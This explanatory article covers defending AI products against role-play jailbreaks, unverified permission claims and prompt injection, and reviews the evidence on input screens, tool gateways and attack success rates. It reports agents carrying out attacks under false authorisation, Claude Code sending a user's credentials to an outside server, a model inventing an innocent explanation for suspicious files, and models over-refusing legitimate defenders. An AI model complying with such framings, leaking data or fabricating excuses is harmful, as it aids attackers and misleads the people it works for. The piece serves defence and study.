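# Hardening AI products at the interface: role-play jailbreaks, chained calls and tool access

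## What the front-end of an AI product can control

A deployed AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a language model and the ordinary software that a company builds around it. That software, the front-end, receives requests, keeps the state of the conversation, screens text, and carries out the model's calls to other programs, known as tools. The operator is the company or developer that runs the product and sets its rules. Many operators rent their model from a developer and cannot alter it, but they decide which text reaches the model and which of its outputs take effect. They can try to detect the stories and false roles that users use to disguise forbidden requests, limit how turns and tool calls follow one another, and restrict which tools the model may call.

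A 2025 espionage campaign involved all three of these controls. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. (An agent is a model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop with little human input.) The group broke into a handful of the organisations. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people mainly approved the move from one phase to the next.

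Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the attackers told Claude, falsely, that the work was defensive testing by a legitimate security firm. Anthropic's two accounts differ on who was presented as the firm's employee. In the full report, the attackers claimed to be employees, while in the shorter summary they told Claude that it was one. The difference matters for anyone building a detector, because the first is an unverified claim of permission and the second is a persona for the model. The attackers also split each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and they connected Claude to mostly standard, open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside software.

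The attackers' own software held the overall plan and supplied the tools, so Anthropic had to judge a stream of plausible requests. It eventually detected the activity because it was sustained, at its peak running to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then banned accounts over ten days as it identified them. This account comes from Anthropic, which was describing its own product and could see only the use of Claude.

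### One request from start to finish

When a user asks an AI office assistant with mailbox access to summarise the morning's email, the front-end receives the message along with facts that may never reach the model, such as which account sent it and how many requests that account has made in the last minute. The operator can inspect all of this, and can refuse the message, cap its length, limit the account's request rate or close the account.

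The front-end joins the message to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The operator writes the system prompt but cannot make the model follow it, because that depends on the model's training. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers build in an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines what the model should do when the system prompt conflicts with a user or with third-party text.

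An input screen can stop a harmful message before the main model sees it. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for companies that build on Claude, recommends using a small, cheap model that returns a single true-or-false verdict on whether the text is harmful.

When the main model runs, an operator who rents it sees only the input and output text, and the remaining choice is which model should answer. Anthropic relies heavily on that choice. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names: Fable, which is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos, which vetted organisations can apply to use. In the previous version, according to Anthropic's system card (the test report a developer publishes with a model), a classifier that blocked a request could pass it to the older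 Claude Opus 4.8 to answer instead of Fable. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless.

The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so to summarise the mail it produces structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The front-end then decides whether to execute the call. The operator has more control at this step than at any other point on the path. A tool gateway, software between the model and its tools that allows, alters or refuses each call, can apply a fixed rule regardless of how a prompt has influenced the model. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, no message can make it send any. The Frontier Model Forum calls such rules deterministic and contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as classifiers, which catch an attack only some of the time.

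A tool result comes back as text, such as thirty emails, one of which may be from an attacker. The operator can scan the text before the model reads it, withhold it, or pass on a stripped summary. Anthropic also advises operators to deliver outside text only in the part of the conversation reserved for tool results, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions that appear there. This protection depends on both the operator's labelling and the developer's training. Scanning has to happen before the model reads the result because an attack may leave no evidence afterwards. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that once a malicious result has led an agent to leak data, the only trace in the log is a successful, authorised call.

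An agent may repeat this loop of calls and results hundreds of times before it writes a reply. The front-end can hold the reply until an output screen has checked it. In recent products, this screen is often an exchange classifier, a model that judges an answer together with the request that produced it. After the user has the reply, the operator can only keep a record and act against the account.

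Training therefore determines how readily the model refuses and whose instructions it ranks first, while the front-end determines what the model can read and act on. Anthropic, which both trains the model and builds the front-end for its own products, says that defences in the model shape only what an agent tends to do, and that protection there "will never be 100% effective". The front-end's checks are also limited, because each examines only one message or call. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a combination of authorised actions can cause harm even when no single action is harmful. The espionage campaign relied on such a combination.

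None of these controls apply to a person who runs an open-weight model privately. The model's developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them, write any system prompt and run the model without any screening. The only remaining restraints are in the model itself, and that person can retrain it. An operator who builds a product on an open-weight model can still add a full set of front-end controls, but they will apply only to people who use the product.

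### Who the adversary is

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. Prompt injection hides instructions in third-party content, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads and may follow, and the user is usually the victim. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term more broadly, calling a user's own attack "direct" prompt injection and the hidden kind "indirect". The narrower sense, which covers only hidden instructions, is more useful for deciding where a control should go.

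In the mailbox example, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The user's request to summarise the mail is innocent, so an input screen correctly passes it, and the attack arrives two steps later. Banning the user's account would punish the wrong person. When a user types a harmful question directly, a scanner on tool results has nothing to scan, and a tight limit on tools does not help if the harm is in the text of the answer.

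An operator also can't infer a model's resistance to jailbreaks from its resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as its predecessor Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document. But in tests of agents without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated.

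Some attacks fall between the two. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher sent an Anthropic employee what looked like a colleague's request to run a ready-made prompt. The prompt included, among routine setup steps, an instruction for Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude Code sent the credentials 24 times. The employee was honest and had entered the instruction, so a defence that looks for departures from what the user asked for would not have detected the attack. Only limits on which files the agent could read and which servers it could contact would have stopped it.

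### Measuring a control

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the blocked result. It depends on both the model and the controls active during testing, so it is most useful when reported with and without those controls. Anthropic reported both figures in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. In one test, attackers planted injections in 129 simulated browser environments and made ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5. With a scanner on incoming tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing calls, none succeeded against either model. In this test, the front-end controls made up for a large difference between the models.

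The scanner had less effect on tasks where the model operates a graphical screen. For Opus 5 run without extended reasoning, 0.43% of attempts succeeded with the scanner alone and 0.39% with no scanner, a difference of one attempt in 2,800.

Recall, false-positive rate and precision describe a detector on its own. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a product receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless requests, so its precision is under 9%, and roughly ten of every eleven requests it stops are harmless. Even a 1% false-positive rate would be a serious problem for most products.

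Operators seldom publish all of these numbers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that Fable 5's safeguards, which the company tuned conservatively, trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so readers can't calculate precision or the false-positive rate from it.

### Fixed tests, adaptive tests and repeated attempts

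A fixed test replays a set of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the product responds and revises the attack. Defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) for this finding.

Developers have also run out of useful fixed tests. Anthropic retired one well-known injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find what those tests missed.

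Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Anthropic reports that on the retired benchmark, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. With p = 0.1% and n = 100, the formula gives 9.5%. Part of the gap may be due to rounding, since a true rate of 0.055% also rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.4%.

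Other models show the same gap, and rounding can explain less of it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier Claude model. The Opus 5 system card has newer figures from a replacement benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
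|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The rows for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from the replacement benchmark. They can be compared with one another, but only loosely, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and tested OpenAI's through the public service, which may include some. The benchmark is also a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that its makers chose because they worked across several models, so a determined attacker should do better than these rows suggest. Anthropic calls the later Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

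In every row, the reported figure is lower than the one calculated by treating attempts as independent, probably because some targets are more vulnerable than others. For example, if 95 of 100 scenarios never fail and the other five fail on 2% of attempts, the average attack success rate on one attempt is 0.1%, and 100 attempts on each scenario would breach about 4% of the scenarios. Each of the five vulnerable scenarios would still have an 87% chance of being breached.

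Anthropic's coding tests for Opus 5 show this clustering. An automated attacker, trained against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios, made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded on 0.56% of attempts and breached 13 scenarios, whereas about 27 would be expected if all were equally vulnerable. The scanner on tool results reduced the number breached to four. An operator whose product resembles one of the 13 should care more about the number of scenarios breached than the success rate per attempt.

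The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards on, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th.

A front-end can limit the number of attempts, which training cannot do. This works fairly directly against jailbreaks, since each failed attempt leaves a trace on an account that the operator can slow down or close. But an injection attacker needs no account and can send one email to a thousand inboxes. A success rate of 0.2% is an average over many different attacks, most of which fail nearly everywhere, so it does not mean that two of the thousand assistants reading those inboxes will obey the email. An email that works on one assistant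 will probably work on many others that run the same model behind the same front-end.

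## Role-play framing and unverified claims of permission

In role-play framing, a user wraps a request in a persona, story or pretended situation. Suppose a model refuses to write a message that would trick an employee into revealing a password. The user can try again by giving the model a persona, such as a con artist who takes any job, or by asking for a fictional scene in which one character sends the message to another. The user can also pose a hypothetical without characters, asking what such a message would look like if someone wanted to write one. Or the user can leave the model's role unchanged and make a permission claim about themselves, for example by saying that they run the company's security training and have approval for an exercise.

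A persona changes the voice of the answer, a fictional scene changes its apparent audience, and a hypothetical removes the stated plan to use it. The message could still come out word for word the same and fool the same employees. A permission claim also leaves the message unchanged, but it adds a factual claim that could be true. If the user really does run the training, the message is ordinary teaching material. A front-end can often disregard a con artist persona because it contains nothing anyone could check, but the right response to a permission claim may depend on whether it is true.

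### Honest requests that fit the definition

A novelist who asks for a villain's dialogue is using a persona and a fictional scene at once. Models already play villains less well than heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a range of leading models 800 characters to play, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had another model deduct points whenever a performance departed from the character's traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, who are selfish and manipulative but not necessarily malicious. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same model with and without it. One of their villains is Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king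 from *Game of Thrones*, and writing what he shouts at a hostile crowd would not help a reader commit a crime.

In a companion app, which offers users an artificial friend or partner, the operator writes the persona into the system prompt, so every conversation is role-play. A detector based only on role-play would flag every message. If the app received a million messages and 1,000 were attacks, the detector would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.1%, the same as flagging messages at random.

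A teacher might ask the model to play a phone fraudster so that pupils can practise recognising pressure tactics. This case is harder because a good simulation resembles a real scam. How much the answer would help a real fraudster depends on how detailed it is. A fraudster would learn little from a short dialogue with obvious warning signs, but could immediately use a polished script that imitates a particular bank's procedures.

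Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, expose a weakness in the definition. Their claims of permission are true, so they aren't playing a role. But the front-end can't distinguish them from criminals who send the same words. The useful category is therefore the unverified claim, whether true or false.

### Judging the frame or judging the answer

An operator could refuse requests because of their framing, or could judge them by what the answer would enable someone to do. The two rules give different results in these cases.

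| Request | Refuse if it contains role-play | Judge what the answer would enable |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist's villain threatens a crowd | Refused | Answered |
| Everyday chat in a companion app | Refused | Answered |
| Teacher's mock scam call | Refused | Answered, without a ready-to-use script |
| Tester asks for a working attack on a client's server | Refused | Depends on whether the claim is true |
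| Harmful question in plain words | Passed | Refused |

Users can also evade the first rule by removing the story. A frame alone is a poor reason to refuse, but it is still evidence, because attackers use some frames far more often than honest users do. A screening model can consider the frame alongside the content of the request.

OpenAI moved towards the second rule with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show why with a question about igniting fireworks material by remote control. They gave OpenAI's earlier model o3 two versions of the question that asked for the same information. The model answered the neutral engineering version in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI had trained it to infer the user's intent from the wording, which an attacker can easily change.

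Under the replacement policy, an answer is unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview but no working procedure. During training, one grader scores each answer's safety s from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, r = h × s, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it does not help. The model can still score well by giving the safe part of an answer or suggesting an alternative.

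Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models that differed only in safety training. The model with the new training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. It was also more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that, like this method, treats safety as a property of the output. Under OpenAI's policy, the user's words can still affect the response, but only by making the model stricter. A clear statement of harmful intent leads to a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

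This rule works well for fiction and personas, but it does not settle the penetration tester's request, because the working attack a tester needs would also make an attack easier for a criminal. The operator can judge from the answer how much is at stake, and if the stakes are high, the operator also needs evidence about the person asking.

### Why a visible request can still succeed

Models that refuse a harmful request often comply when it is framed as role-play, even though the prompt usually still states the request in plain language. Chowdhury, Chang and Li investigated why in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (August 2026), using four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

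Researchers took 920 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless version of each with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then placed both versions inside four role-play wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a wrapper, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

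The researchers used the paired requests to look for the cause inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers separately for the harmful requests and their harmless partners, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference, or contrast, measures how strongly the model's internal state separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They calculated it twice, once across the words of the request and once at the tokens that mark where the model's answer begins.

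If r is the contrast without the wrapper and δ is the contrast with it, the share that survives is approximately

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨δ, r⟩ measures how far δ points in the direction of r. A value of 1 means the wrapper left the contrast at full strength in that direction, and 0 means it removed it. On AdvBench, in the later layers of three models, the value at the request was 0.75 to 0.80 for requests where the wrapper had overturned a refusal. At the start of the answer it was only 0.09 to 0.14. Where the model still refused despite the wrapper, it was 0.26 to 0.30. So the models' internal states still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction had faded by the point where the model starts to answer or refuse.

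The researchers then edited the internal states directly. Adding the missing contrast back at the start of the answer restored refusal, at the best settings, in 100% of the cases where the wrapper had removed it. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests made models stop refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These figures come from an exploratory search that used the same requests to choose the edit and to measure its effect, but they do show that the state at this point influences refusal. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier hypothesis that fits this result, namely that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer and an attack becomes much easier once it gets past them.

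The edits would make a poor defence as they stand, because one that reversed the effect of the fictional or professional scenario also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

Chowdhury and colleagues also split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and answer format, and tested all eight combinations. Adding the closing instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points on average, and adding a scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4. For these wrappers, a filter for phrases that assign the model a persona would have targeted the least important part.

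The headline fall in refusals is confounded because the plain prompts included a standard system message, "You are a helpful assistant", and the wrapped prompts did not. Gemma's format has no place for a system message, so neither set of its prompts had one, yet it showed the same pattern. The eight-way comparison also kept the system message constant, so the missing message probably does not explain the fall. A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote all four wrappers and gave each a professional purpose, so the findings may not carry over to romance, fantasy or other fiction. The models tested are also much smaller than current commercial ones.

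The signal that survives at the request is encouraging for operators. A separate classifier only has to label the request, not begin an answer in character, so it may catch requests that the main model lets through.

A developer can instead train the model to respond the same way with and without the frame. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, ran an automated search for personas that defeated a model's refusals, then trained the model to answer each harmful request as it would without the persona. The training also included examples of safe and helpful answers. On a separate set of personas, average attack success fell from 60.1% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% and from 12.8% to 17.9%, respectively, while scores on a role-playing test barely changed. Irpan and colleagues applied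 a related method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and cut attack success on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained three small models on their own current answers and report that the models resisted close to 99% of attacks from an attacker trained against each one. Their example of a success is a refusal to write a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim, but a screenwriter would consider that refusal a mistake. All these methods train the model to disregard the frame, even though it matters for some fiction and for every true claim of permission. Operators who rent a model also cannot use these methods.

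### Permission claims in practice

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs and other files from attackers who had used AI tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time the attacker stated that the work was allowed, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate encoding or similar tricks. Many attackers claimed to own the target. Others described the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people attack systems built for practice. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly used the contest label while targeting live surveillance-camera services, and the assistant carried out more than 4,200 tool actions over two sessions.

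A brief, unverified claim can be enough to make a model drop an objection. In one bulk email operation, the operator wanted to send account notices to tens of millions of addresses to find out which were still active. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up to the operator's site and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to the site's former users, the model withdrew its objection and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

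Another attacker stored the claim in the assistant's persistent memory, with a note that all targets were "pre-approved", so that it applied to every later session. A screen that checks only the latest message would miss this claim, but the front-end manages the memory, so it can check what users write there.

In several sessions, some models asked for a bug bounty page or a written scope of work before testing a company's systems. But one operator's logs contain both a refusal to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and sessions in which "it's my own site" was enough for the model to start password attacks. That operator may have been a real consultant, at least part of the time. Another user, who appeared to be a legitimate researcher, gave the model a detailed list of permitted and forbidden targets from a private bug bounty programme, and the model cooperated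 fully.

These logs show that a bare claim of permission was enough in a variety of real operations, but not how often such claims succeed. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Talos found the logs because attackers had exposed them online by mistake. Careful attackers are therefore probably under-represented, as are people who gave up after an early refusal and left little to find. Talos also gives no total number of attempts from which to calculate a rate.

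*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested the effect of claimed permission by asking models to approve or reject harmful prompts, some with a note saying that a supervisor had authorised the action. Qwen2.5-32B, one of nine models tested, approved 12.2% of 754 harmful prompts without the note and 26.7% with it. When the note carried a visible "unverified" label, the model approved 12.9%, almost the same as without the note. The front-end can easily add such a label when it passes a user's claim to another model.

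Labelling a claim as unverified may not always stop a model from relying on it. In *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026), models reviewed insurance, university and banking requests under instructions to rely only on verified facts. Each request that they should have denied lacked one required item, such as a receipt. The customer's note, labelled as unverified, could assert the missing fact or say that a supervisor had already approved the request. The study found that models can favour such claims when the customer sends them separately.

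Honest users can be refused more often when they say they have permission. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2%. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. Among prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not.

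Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when a task already looked suspicious, which would explain part of the gap. When the researchers retried the same tasks without the authorisation wording, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the wording itself caused some of the refusals. The models date from 2024 and each prompt was a single question, while the Talos logs include long sessions in which attackers could keep arguing. Together, the findings point to a weakness in how models treat authorisation claims, which can sway their decisions in either direction without providing any evidence.

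The operator also cannot rely on the model to check who the user is. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped develop them. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write a test that only a real developer could pass. Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said the answers could not prove identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, graded answers that the researchers had prepared partly from public information, and accepted the user as a developer.

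The false identity did not clearly give the user any new access. Replies from Qwen and Mistral indicated that it gave none, although these were the models' own accounts of what they would do. Llama still refused requests for secrets such as passwords and server names. The danger is greater in a product whose front end stores the model's verdict and later treats it as a login.

An operator can avoid most of these errors by judging the request as if the user had made no claim. If the answer would be acceptable for any member of the public, the model can give it, and honest defenders are no longer penalised for mentioning their job. If it would be acceptable only for an authorised person, the front-end needs proof from a source the user cannot modify, such as an account record or a signed scope of work.

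## Screening the prompt before the model sees it

An input screen classifies a request before the model answers it, so every design relies on assumptions about how attacks differ from ordinary messages. Several of the best-known designs date from 2023, when researchers were responding to attacks that added computer-generated gibberish to harmful requests. Role-play attacks contain no gibberish and violate most of these assumptions.

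### Words that past attackers used

The simplest screen looks for suspicious words. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one that scored prompts on signs such as "ignore", "secret" and repeated tokens. They abandoned it because it flagged harmless prompts that contained common words and missed newer attacks that used different wording.

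The main screen is a statistical classifier. It strips out punctuation and common words such as "the", and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms. Each word or short phrase gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the prompt and falls with its frequency in prompts generally. A linear support vector machine (SVM), trained on about 28,000 labelled prompts, multiplies each weight by a learned number, adds up the results and blocks the prompt if the total falls on the attack side of a threshold. The classifier is fast and runs on an ordinary processor, but it relies on new attacks sharing vocabulary with old ones and on harmless prompts mostly not sharing it.

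### Screens for machine-made attacks

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack from 2023, searches for a short string that makes a model comply when the attacker puts it after a harmful request. The strings usually look like nonsense, so a screen can look for text that a language model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt x made of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

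where P is the probability that a reference model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though it had been guessing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000. A perplexity filter blocks anything above a chosen threshold.

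These filters work well on the attacks they target. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), they caught every prompt from the automated attack but also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. In Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable strings but poorly against one that generates readable text. A single threshold may also not suit every topic, because code, web addresses and mathematics can look improbable too.

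Erase-and-check relies on the position of the added string. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) start with any filter that labels text as harmful or safe. They run it on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, erasing up to d tokens. They block the prompt if the filter flags any version.

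Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and adds a suffix s of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions must then be exactly P, so the suffix can't rescue a request that the filter would have caught on its own. In symbols,

E[EC(P + s)] ≥ E[h(P)] for every s with |s| ≤ d

where h(P) is 1 if the filter flags P and 0 if it does not, EC is the corresponding verdict of the whole procedure, and E is the average over a set of harmful requests. The procedure is therefore at least as good on attacked requests as the filter is on plain ones. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues measured 92% detection on 520 plain harmful requests, which guarantees at least 92% detection with any suffix of up to d tokens.

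The guarantee does not cover harmless prompts, and every extra version gives the filter another chance to flag one by mistake. The procedure still passed 97% of harmless prompts with d set to 20. Computing time is a bigger problem when the attacker can place tokens anywhere, because the number of versions to check then grows roughly as nᵈ for a prompt of n tokens. Even with a small, fast filter, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

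SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of machine-made strings, which often stop working if a few characters change. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly alters characters in each, has the main model answer all of them and goes with the majority outcome. (It therefore wraps the main model and runs it N times, unlike a true screen.) If the alterations break the attack in each copy with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that they break it in at least half is

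Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

With ten copies, voting has a 95% chance of stopping the attack if α is 0.7, but only about a 0.2% chance if α is 0.1. Voting therefore helps only if the alterations already break the attack fairly often.

Two related methods alter the wording instead of the characters. Semantic smoothing has a model paraphrase, summarise or translate the prompt several times. Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the tokens and has the model fill in the gaps. Both then take a vote across the responses to the altered prompts. Both work only if rewriting destroys the attack but keeps the meaning of an honest request.

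### Why a fluent story gets through

The request for the password-stealing message in a fictional scene is written in ordinary English, so its perplexity is ordinary too. A few typos do not change what the user is asking for, and a faithful paraphrase still asks for the deceptive message. A model that has to fill in hidden words can infer what they probably were from the rest of the story, so it rebuilds the attack.

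Erase-and-check could work if the story were short and the request plainly worded, since deleting the story would expose the request. But real role-play prompts are long. Those that Pratap and colleagues collected averaged about 400 tokens, while Kumar and colleagues tested deletions of at most 30. The harmful request is also often part of the plot, and then no deletion can isolate it.

### Testing the assumptions on public jailbreaks

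In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published an audit of these defences. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own design. The prompts used role-play, personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. For each defence, the researchers wrote down its assumption and the pattern of results they would expect if the assumption failed, before looking at the data. They then ran the prompts on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with and without each defence. (They also tested a monitor for long conversations, which missed most successful attacks.)

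The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for single prompts.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
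| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 | 11.5 |

No defence changed the average by more than 2.7 points in either direction. In 11 of the 30 pairs of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which covered every prompt and model at five thresholds. Of those records, 346 were successful jailbreaks. The attacks had perplexity at or below that of ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most honest users.

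Self-denoised smoothing produced the clearest improvement on Granite, where the rate fell from 56% to 28%. Hiding 30% of the tokens apparently removed enough of the story to weaken the attack on that model. With the same defence, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 36%, although the rise was not statistically significant and 7% of its runs ended in software errors.

The finding that defences can make models less safe is weaker than it looks. Five of the 11 worsened pairs involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter. These defences either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so they can't make a model answer something it would otherwise have refused. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% and Gemma's from 0% to 5% probably reflect differences between runs, in either the models' answers or their labels. The largest increase, Phi-4's 14 points with SmoothLLM, is only slightly bigger than DeepSeek's.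 Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos make a request look less like those the model learned to refuse, which is plausible. The increase is significant on its own (p ≈ 0.03), but they did not correct for making 30 comparisons.

In the audit's test of erase-and-check, attack success was 13.16% whether the researchers deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. They infer that the harmful content has no particular location. They also report 283 records in which every shortened version was unsafe, and count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, a single unsafe version is enough to block the prompt, so all 283 should have been blocked. The audit may therefore have used a different rule, and its figures for this defence deserve less weight than the argument about why it should fail.

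The audit could show a benefit from the defences only on Phi-4 and Granite, because the other four models refused all 100 prompts without any defence. Developers may have trained those four on these or similar public prompts. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers, and people checked only a subset. One prompt that the researchers print in full sets up a story and asks only for a short acknowledgement, so a model could accept the role without writing anything harmful in that reply.

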